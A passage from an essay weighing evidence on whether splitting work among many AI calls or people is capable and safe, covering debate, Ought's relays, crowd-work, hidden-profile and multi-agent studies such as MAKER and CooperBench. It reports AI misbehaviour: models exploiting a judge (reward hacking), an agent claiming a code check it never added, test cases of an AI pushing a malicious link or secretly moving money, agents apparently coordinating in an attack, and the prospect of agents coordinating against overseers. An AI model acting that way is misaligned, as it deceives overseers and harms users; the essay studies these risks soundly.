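Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used questions about long reading passages to train the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to find its mistakes. Larger language models judged the final claims. The training didn't produce truthful reasoning. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say their models' small size wasn't the only cause. However, their starting model had only about a billion parameters, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure would remain in a much stronger one.

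Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a single model on an AI judge's scores for mathematics problems. The scores kept rising, but the model's real accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) ran a small trial with 100 school mathematics questions and found that debate gave truthful models a bigger advantage over lying ones than any other method tested. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat advice from a single AI only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. These experiments support using an opponent as a check, but they mostly used problems with definite answers, which are a poor test of what happens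 when neither side can find the error.

### Verified pieces and untested wholes

Another approach, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls "contract-first decomposition", would let an AI delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. *DelegateEval* (2026) explains that if a subtask is too subjective or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until automated tests, formal proofs or another suitable method can verify each piece. The delegator can also reserve some pieces for people.

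Splitting a task into checked parts could work well for much of software security, but it doesn't always make a question easier to verify. To decide whether a line of alignment research is promising, for example, workers can check its proofs, rerun its experiments and confirm its citations. Even if all of these are sound, someone still has to judge whether the research is likely to help, and splitting the task further doesn't turn that judgement into something workers can test.

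Verified pieces can also fail together. For example, one part of a program checks that a user may change a file with a certain name, and another part then opens the file with that name and changes it. Both parts meet their specifications, but between the two steps an attacker can make the name point to the system's password file. Programmers can prevent this by requiring that the name point to the same file during the check and the edit, but that is a requirement on the two parts together, and someone has to think of it. Checking every part is enough only if someone has also checked that the rules for combining them are correct.

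Rules for what a large group of AI agents must not do together are even harder to write in advance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI by itself. They might work together like a company, or interact through a market in which prices combine what each agent knows. Most safety methods assume a single powerful system, so developers could test every agent and still miss what the group can do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and ensuring that the system is safe. Agents can also start working together without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

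People who want to use decomposition for a pivotal act are trying to build a patchwork with great abilities. But if the capability claim is true, the limits of each call don't restrict what the whole system could do if it went wrong. The developers would then have to test the complete system. They could try it on smaller projects first, but even if it behaves well on those, it may behave differently when it has enough power to change the world, and they can't safely find out by giving it that power.

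## Experiments with people working on fragments

Researchers can test decomposition on people by giving each person a few minutes and a fragment of a problem. Ought did this from 2018 until the end of 2019, because the AI of the time was too weak to reason about open-ended questions. It first tested the capability claim by checking whether a group could solve a problem when each person saw only a small part of it. It later came closer to testing the safety claim by checking whether such people could tell a good answer from a bad one.

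### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, programmers working in relays for Ought solved puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player in a relay saw only the problem. Each player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor before the next player took over both. The relay ended when somebody's program produced the right answer, which the website could confirm.

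A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem, and Ought expected the relay to be much slower. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the problems.

This result is not as bad as it sounds. Forty-eight hours for 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, which might not have been enough for one person working alone. Many chains ran out of players. One relay was counted as a failure even though it stopped after 13 attempts with an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million.

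The longest chain had plenty of time in total, with 41 players spending nearly seven hours on one problem, but it probably failed because of a bug. The players had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept a record of the digits each number had used so far, but one line failed to mark the first digit as used. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. By then the problem and the code were so complicated that a player could add to the program in a ten-minute turn but would have struggled to find the bug.

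One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes it took the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific, self-contained job. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug is harder to separate out, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

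Ought found that it helped to spend part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player, to write tests for parts of the program, and to keep a list of tasks. Players usually needed several attempts before they worked this way, because people naturally try to get as far as they can in their own ten minutes.

Ought drew no firm conclusion, because it hadn't carefully compared the relays with people solving the same problems alone, and players might have improved with practice. Some players couldn't have solved these problems alone either, so nobody could tell how many of the failures were due to splitting the work. Ought said only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than single programmers on this kind of puzzle.

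In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex and colleagues had chains of players adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Later players built faster wheels, although they understood no better than earlier ones why the wheels were fast. This supports the idea that a group can improve something without understanding it, at least when each attempt gives a clear measurement. But better notes don't always help. When players could also pass on written theories, those theories could hold back the next player, apparently by discouraging further experiments too soon.

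### Trees of reading questions

Ought also built a web app called Mosaic, which organised the work as a tree and showed each participant only their own part of it. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

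A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was still confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, Ought thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it doubted that these questions had tested the really difficult part.

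Most sessions gave people about 90 seconds for each piece of work, and the rush may have made the task needlessly hard. Ought came to prefer limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. This is a better test of decomposition because it restricts the information passed between subtasks but leaves people time to think. Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. They directly answered the subquestions that people could obviously have split further, so that the other participants could spend their time on the ones that were less clearly divisible.

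### Judges who can't read the review

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. The usual reason for judging instead is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) adds that there was little point in rebuilding from fragments what an expert could already do whole. Producing answers to interesting questions had also required extremely large trees of subtasks.

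In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review, never all of it. Two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, each proposed an answer. The experts could mislead the judge, but not by inventing quotations or lying about where in the review a quotation appeared. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each time the experts gave competing answers, a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. Eventually some judge had to decide without asking anything further.

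By October 2019 more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total, but Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In one tree, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions and 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers elsewhere, which made the game more like the debates Irving and colleagues had proposed.

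Ought had expected good ways of splitting the question to emerge as people tried to win. Instead, many players found tactics that depended on the rules of the game or on features of album reviews. Ought decided it needed a few people to work on strategies full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. This bears on the capability claim because it suggests that choosing how to split a question takes skill even when the pieces are easy. People also made careless mistakes that could let the dishonest expert win, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their votes.

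In a later, much simpler experiment, Ought (2020) wrote short arguments of one to five steps for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant only one step. When participants saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true from false. They did better when the argument had one or two layers of supporting steps. With two layers, they were more likely to find at least one implausible step in an argument for a false claim. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgements.

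This is some of the most direct evidence from people for the safety claim, since participants caught bad arguments without seeing them in full. But it is weak evidence, because a method that is already fragile with five steps gives little reason for confidence about an obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps.

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019, having neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis, and built Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. Ought planned to automate more and more of their reasoning, and saw this as a way to learn how to delegate thinking safely in general. In October 2020, its *Judgmental forecasting today* still listed factored cognition and factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches".

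### Crowd workers and changing plans

Researchers who study online labour had been working on a similar problem for commercial reasons. Websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let anyone pay strangers to do small tasks, and the researchers wanted to know whether such tasks could be combined to produce something complicated.

In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Hahn, Chang and colleagues had crowd workers write articles that answered everyday questions, such as how to unclog a drain. Some workers found web pages and copied useful passages, others grouped the passages by topic, and others wrote and edited the sections. No task paid more than about a dollar, and no worker was in charge of the article. The researchers tried the system on eleven questions, and raters generally judged its articles favourably against leading web pages on the same subjects.

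This is good evidence that people who each see only a part can produce a coherent whole. But Hahn and colleagues designed the stages themselves, so much of the integrator's work was done before any worker started. They could do this because most articles of this kind need the same steps. An article on drains can also have sections on plungers and chemical cleaners that barely affect each other.

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied work that was harder to plan. They followed 22 workers in six online teams, each developing a website using a workflow, a fixed sequence of tasks. The workflow helped people coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing the plan when they needed to. The researchers argued that all sufficiently complex work requires changes that nobody can foresee, so a better workflow would not solve the problem. Six case studies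 can show how this happens, but not how often, or how much better the same teams would have done without a workflow. Still, this is the difficulty in Yudkowsky's planning argument, where a project has to change course after a surprise.

The same research group tried to solve this problem in *Flash Organizations* (2017). Valentine, Retelny and colleagues hired online freelancers into roles, teams and a hierarchy, much as a film producer assembles a crew of strangers. Members could propose changes to the tasks and the organisation during the project. Three such organisations, given six weeks each, produced an app for ambulance crews, a storytelling game and a web portal for planning workshops. Workers could come and go, but each organisation had a leader who stayed with the project and approved changes. These projects therefore support splitting complex work among strangers, but only with an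 integrator who follows it from beginning to end.

### Evidence that nobody puts together

People can also fail when they are free to talk about everything they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and four bad ones, while candidate B had four of each. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A.

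In another version, each student read about all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones. For B, each read about all four good qualities but only one bad one. Together the four students still had all the information, and they could discuss it for as long as they needed. Only 24% of these groups chose A.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best answer emerges only when people combine what they know. Groups miss that answer partly because a fact is less likely to come up when fewer people know it. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a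 hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everybody had all the information.

A tree of calls could make the same mistake without any conversation between workers. If each worker reports only a preferred candidate, all four will honestly say B. If they count qualities instead, each will report that A has two good ones and four bad ones. These add up to eight good and sixteen bad, because nothing in the reports shows that all four workers counted the same bad qualities. To find the right answer, the integrator needs the qualities themselves, or at least a label for each. A designer who knows about the problem can easily include them, but has to know in advance which details the integrator will need. Researchers have since given hidden profiles to language models as well.

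### An AI that passes its doubts to people

More recent experiments combine human workers with an AI that does the splitting. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to divide each question into about nine subtasks. The model answered every subtask and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Subtasks rated below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, went to people recruited online, who could also correct the model's other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

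The researchers tested this on 122 questions chosen because the model was unsure of its answers. They compared the results with those of people and of the AI working alone, using a majority vote where several people or runs had answered. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require web searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
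| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with people working alone, splitting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on searchable facts, 25 on long stories and 18 on the very hard academic questions. These gains were two, four and two extra correct answers, so they could easily be luck. On the stories, the AI did almost all the subtasks, and the result was no better than when the AI worked alone. Overall, the split system did worse than either people or the AI working alone.

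Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a question divides into independent parts. To identify a politician from several clues, one person can look up each clue, and the model can then combine the results. But many of the science questions required an answer to satisfy several technical constraints at once. Sometimes the model was confident about every subtask and still reached the wrong conclusion. The volunteers also lacked the necessary expertise. The drop on these questions may be overstated, because the correct option was always listed first and people working alone may have favoured it.

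The deception questions asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The summary in the paper's main text reports a change of zero on these questions, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero, from 4 out of 7 on one dataset, 1 out of 6 on another and 4 out of 4 on the third. Random guessing would very probably have got some of the 17 questions right.

The reason was how the model split the work. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor could be trusted. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about all of them, so it sent none to a person.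 Even correct answers to all 14 might not have revealed the theft.

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised method in which the model first states the overall objective and then explains how each subtask relates to it. They also used many more questions (3,957), and the whole study had 416 human raters. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the revised method.

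Despite this small improvement, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong when it worked alone. On questions Gemini got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. The assisted raters made more of the same mistakes as the AI. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents also fell slightly, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

Shi and colleagues found that the model had often already filled in the answers. On questions about cultural knowledge, it had answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the changes. The result is still worrying for the safety claim, because human checkers are most useful where the AI is wrong, and an average can improve even while people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

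### From volunteers to copies of a model

Many of the difficulties in these experiments may not affect AI. A relay player could spend a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, but a language model can read them in seconds. Ought's volunteers were new to working in fragments, whereas developers could train a model on thousands of attempts and reward it when the final answer is right. Models also know far more chemistry than most people recruited online. Experiments with a few dozen volunteers also can't show what millions of model calls might do.

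Using copies of one model would also remove the differences in skill that made the relay hard to interpret. But it would make voting less useful, because copies tend to share their mistakes.

Failures caused by missing information are more likely to carry over to AI workers. A better worker could give better advice about weeds, but couldn't report a malicious link that the subtask didn't mention. An AI had split that task, so human inexperience didn't cause the failure. It is less clear whether the bug in the 41-person relay would carry over. A modern model could probably read the whole program in one call and find the mistake, but a project large enough to end the acute risk period would contain much more than one call can read.

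It is also hard to generalize from the successes. An article about drains and a question about an album review are both tasks one person could handle alone in an afternoon. Success on them can show that people can work in fragments, but not that working in fragments is enough to solve a problem no individual could.

A fair test would have the same workers solve equally hard problems both whole and in fragments, with the same total time and plenty of practice. Ought never ran such a test with people, and it would be hard to do, because someone who has solved a problem alone can't then work on it in a relay without already knowing the solution. Language models avoid this difficulty because nothing carries over from one call to the next.

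## Controlled experiments with language models

Experiments with language models are also cheap to repeat, so a single one can include thousands or even millions of calls.

### Book summaries and isolated subquestions

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them far too long for the model to process at once. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one was left. The people training it could judge each step by comparing a short summary with the text it came from, so they didn't have to read the book. Raters who had read the books gave about 5% of the final summaries a score typical of human-written ones. Many of the others read like lists of events, a natural result when the model summarises chapter 2 without the later text that shows which details matter.

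Two years later, researchers at Anthropic had a model split questions into subquestions and answer each one in a separate call. They compared this with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps in a single reply. Splitting improved accuracy less than chain-of-thought reasoning did, but its written steps were a better guide to what determined the answer. For example, when the first option was correct in every sample question, the model was less likely to favour the first option in the real question if it used separate calls. This supports the safety claim, because an overseer can learn more from reading the steps.

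Developers have since trained models to reason at length within a single call, which gives much of the benefit of working in steps without needing separate workers. Newer experiments mostly use either tasks too long for one call to do reliably or groups of agents (models that can use tools and act over many turns).

### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models that try to write out all the moves themselves can usually manage five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but start to fail with more.

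*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. MAKER used a separate subtask for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it hadn't moved on the previous turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it.

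The notes passed along in this relay never get longer, because the position and the last move contain everything the next player needs. The player who takes over at move 500,000 doesn't need to know how the first 499,999 went. Ought's programmers didn't have this advantage and had to work with ten-page documents.

MAKER also asked for each move several times. It kept requesting replies until one answer had k more votes than any other, and then used that answer. To see how much this helps, suppose each reply is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The wrong answer now wins by k, and the new series is less likely than the original by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This is true of every such series, so it also gives the odds that the vote as a whole comes out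 right. The chance of getting one move right is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each reply is right 99% of the time, each extra vote of lead required multiplies the odds that the chosen move is correct by 99. With a required lead of two votes (k = 2), the odds are 9,801 to 1 for each move, and the system would make about 107 errors over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the odds are 970,299 to 1, and the system would make about one error on average, with a 34% chance of making none. With k = 4, the chance of making none rises to 99%, and each move takes only about one more reply than with k = 3.

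The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. But this works only if the subtasks are small. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, only about one reply in 23,000 would be completely right, so the system would have to request a huge number of replies before several agreed.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, with k = 3. The model made roughly one error in 1,000 replies, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. The system requested at least three replies per move, more than three million in total.

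It also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Replies of more than about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) were right only about 90% of the time, because the model tended to make an early mistake and then reason in circles. Long replies were rare, so removing them did little to raise average accuracy. Discarding bad replies helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

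The formula assumes errors are independent. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a particular move and its wrong replies all agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four gives it only 16% of the time. One such move in a million would probably ruin the run, and requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely.

MAKER came closest to this at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. Some replies read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. In sample replies, the same illegal move appears with two different resulting positions, so the wrong votes were split. In an earlier test, though, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times.

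MAKER shows that a weak, unreliable worker can carry out an extremely long plan if the plan divides into steps with clear answers. This is strong evidence for part of the capability claim. It also means that a model that makes a thousand times as many mistakes can be used to reach the one-in-a-million error rate that would cause problems in the 20-variable logic tree.

However, people supplied both the strategy and the split, and a short computer program can solve the same puzzle in under a second. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately used the puzzle to test only whether a model could carry out a plan, not whether it had the insight to make one. In a preliminary experiment on making plans, the model itself repeatedly split multiplication problems into two simpler ones and voted on both the splits and the answers. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit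 ones, although it must have seen ways of splitting a multiplication many times in training.

The researchers also argue that tiny steps would improve safety, because developers could restrict the information each call receives, audit each call, and use smaller, less dangerous models. They didn't test this. Voting checks only whether copies of a model agree, so it wouldn't catch a bad disposition that all the copies share. And like the bank tellers, workers who each see one step couldn't tell whether the strategy belonged to a harmful plan.

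### Teams against single agents

In most useful work, the steps aren't all known in advance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on more realistic tasks. The current version, from 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of test problems.

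The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a program simply joined their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they agreed. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to each other. Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computing.

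The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much the best and worst kinds of team changed it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
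| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

A centralised team did best on financial analysis, raising success from 35% to 63%. One agent could look through news and regulation, another read a company's official filings, and a third study its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The agents didn't have to wait for each other, and each could search more deeply than a single agent that had to cover everything.

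The Minecraft tasks had the opposite result. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, put the stone in the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check what materials were available, although every agent could already see them. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The team used up much of its fixed budget on messages.

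Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work came from mistakes and misunderstandings spreading through the team. Compared with a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, in which the coordinator could catch errors before combining the results. These figures come from an analysis of the text that agents produced while working, not from a count of wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the factor didn't significantly predict success.

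Still, the comparison supports using a central checker and shows how much MAKER depends on voting. The independent teams had several agents but no way to compare their answers, so one agent's error went into the result unchecked.

The researchers found that adding agents tended to reduce success on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They explain that such tasks leave less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. When they tested this on 16 combinations of model and task from the software and command-line problems, it held for 15.

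The threshold is less firmly established than it sounds. Decentralised teams improved slightly on office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%, but gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents scored only 34%. Kim and colleagues describe the tendency of extra agents to help less on tasks that single agents do well as their most robust finding. But this effect was no longer significant once they allowed for results on the same set of problems being related. Their strictest test supported only the finding that success is higher on tasks that single agents do well. With just six sets of problems, it is hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from the effect of a task that doesn't divide well.

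The full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success on held-out results. It was better at identifying the best team structure, which it did in 87% of held-out cases, against 20% for a random guess. It did not predict success rates well for a kind of task absent from its data. This matters for pivotal acts because nobody has a set of completed ones from which to estimate how well a team would do.

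The equal budgets also make the study more useful to companies than to people who want to split work for safety. Someone trying to end the acute risk period might be willing to give a team ten times the computation of a single agent if that made the work safer. The average budget was only 4,800 tokens per attempt, or a few thousand words, so messages between agents left few tokens for reasoning. A larger budget might reduce the losses on the Minecraft tasks, but it wouldn't make the unnecessary agents useful.

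### Two agents editing the same program

Software is a good place to test what gets lost when work is split between workers, because researchers can combine the pieces and run tests on the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, working in its own copy and seeing only its own instructions. In one task, one agent had to make images editable as part of the process that saves them, and the other had to add a backup to the same process.

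The two agents could message each other at any time. When the agents finished, the researchers merged their changes and tested both features. The researchers had already written a combined solution for each task, so they knew the two features could work together.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Very easy tasks left agents plenty of effort to spare for coordination, and a single agent also did badly on very hard ones.

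Letting the agents talk made no significant difference to their success, even though some spent as much as 20% of their actions on messages. The messages did help agents avoid changing the same lines. When one of them sent a plan in the first turn, their changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines but failed because they had never discussed which values their code should use.

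The researchers read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't have found out because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

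These results suggest that promises between workers are an unreliable interface between subtasks, and that workers need something they can check. An agent could send the actual code connecting the two features, or run the other agent's tests on a merged version before finishing. CooperBench allowed neither a shared copy nor an integrator. It therefore tested workers who were left to sort out the details of a divided job themselves, and doesn't show how well the same models would do with a coordinator who tests the combined program every few minutes.

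In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the drop may be because larger teams had more to get right, if each extra agent brought another feature. If each feature independently succeeded 83% of the time, two would both succeed about 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The actual results with three and four agents were worse, so interference between the agents probably accounts for the rest.

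### Facts that models keep to themselves

The student groups that chose the wrong candidate had all the necessary facts among their members but failed to combine them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models make the same mistake.

In one of their tasks, four agents have to decide whether to evacuate people to a town in the west, a town in the east or a hill in the north. All four know that the western town has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that the eastern town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to the hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

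- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire has stopped the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the hill, which people can still reach by road. But each fact alone looks like a minor detail, so an agent has little reason to mention it.

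Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The models could use the facts once someone had mentioned them, but they rarely asked what the others knew and soon agreed on whatever the shared facts suggested. Larger groups did worse, and models that reasoned better alone weren't reliably better in groups.

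The researchers also gave three of the tasks to people. When the facts were divided among a group, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%. The model did better than people with all the facts, but its accuracy fell more when the facts were divided.

Nobody told the agents that they had different information, which made the tasks harder than they would be in a well-designed system. Li and colleagues found that simple rules for structured communication improved the results substantially. An integrator could also ask every worker for a full list of facts and then decide alone, which would put it in much the same position as the single agent that scored 80.7%. This works as long as the integrator can read all the lists. On a project with millions of facts, workers would have to choose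 which ones to report, and they would again have to recognise that a detail is important when its importance depends on information another worker has.

More discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication in such groups, points out that adding agents or rounds can reinforce errors the models share, or lead the group to settle too soon on a persuasive wrong answer.

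### How many agents

If every agent can talk to every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and they estimate from a fitted curve that a team of ten would take about 157. When they tested teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

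In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used between one and 32 agents to develop eight web applications. For most of the applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. They call this number optimal, which is misleading because total tokens kept rising as they added agents. That test also didn't measure how well the applications worked, so it can't show that eight agents are better than one.

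They then proposed a team with one coordinator and several specialists, who talk directly to each other only when their tasks depend on each other. The design follows Fred Brooks, a software engineer who compared a good programming team to a surgeon with assistants. The team's work was similar in quality to that of other multi-agent systems but took longer.

These limits on team size don't apply to MAKER, which made millions of calls without any conversation between them. Each call took a position from the one before and passed on a new one, so adding moves didn't add links between distant calls. The difficulty of coordinating a project therefore depends more on how much each worker has to know about the others than on the number of calls.

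### When one model gets better

Single models have improved quickly, which could remove the reason for splitting work. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research by Gao and others, which found that teams gained less as the underlying models improved and that the best models often did better alone. The 45% threshold, as far as it holds, also suggests that a model that keeps improving at a task will eventually pass the point at which adding agents helps.

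But people then give the better model harder tasks. By MAKER's formula, a single agent that gets each move right 99% of the time has an even chance of making 69 moves without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of making 693. A 500-move puzzle that once needed voting may no longer need it. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the 99.9% model has an even chance of making about 690 million moves without an error. Splitting therefore loses its value on the old puzzle but is still useful on much longer ones, provided that someone can still supply the steps and that the errors remain independent.

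Kim and colleagues found that stronger models raised success for every kind of team, roughly in proportion to the models' ability. The main models they tested, like those in CooperBench, all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers hadn't trained most of them to work together. Khatua and colleagues saw pairs of agents occasionally divide the work clearly, reserve parts of the program for each other or settle a disagreement before starting. They expect training could make this more common. Such training would strengthen the capability claim, but models that coordinate well with each other could also coordinate against their overseers.

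People who want to split work for safety need to know whether many small calls to a model they trust can match one long run of a stronger model they don't trust. Comparing a team with an equally strong single agent is the wrong test for them, because they would accept a worse result from a team if they could trust it more.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the integrator must be the most capable member of a team. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams that searched the web. Teams with weak coordinators and strong workers did better than teams with strong coordinators and weak workers. This is some evidence that the integrator need not be the most capable member, at least when the task is to collect separate facts, but it is less encouraging for the use of weak workers. In a preliminary comparison, centralised teams with a mixture of models also scored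 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

MAKER is the best example of weak workers doing something that stronger models couldn't do in one attempt. A similar result would be much more relevant to molecular engineering or alignment research if the small model had to find the strategy as well as follow it. To test the safety claim too, experimenters would have to make some workers dishonest and see whether checking their pieces was enough to stop them.

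## What human organisations lose when they divide work

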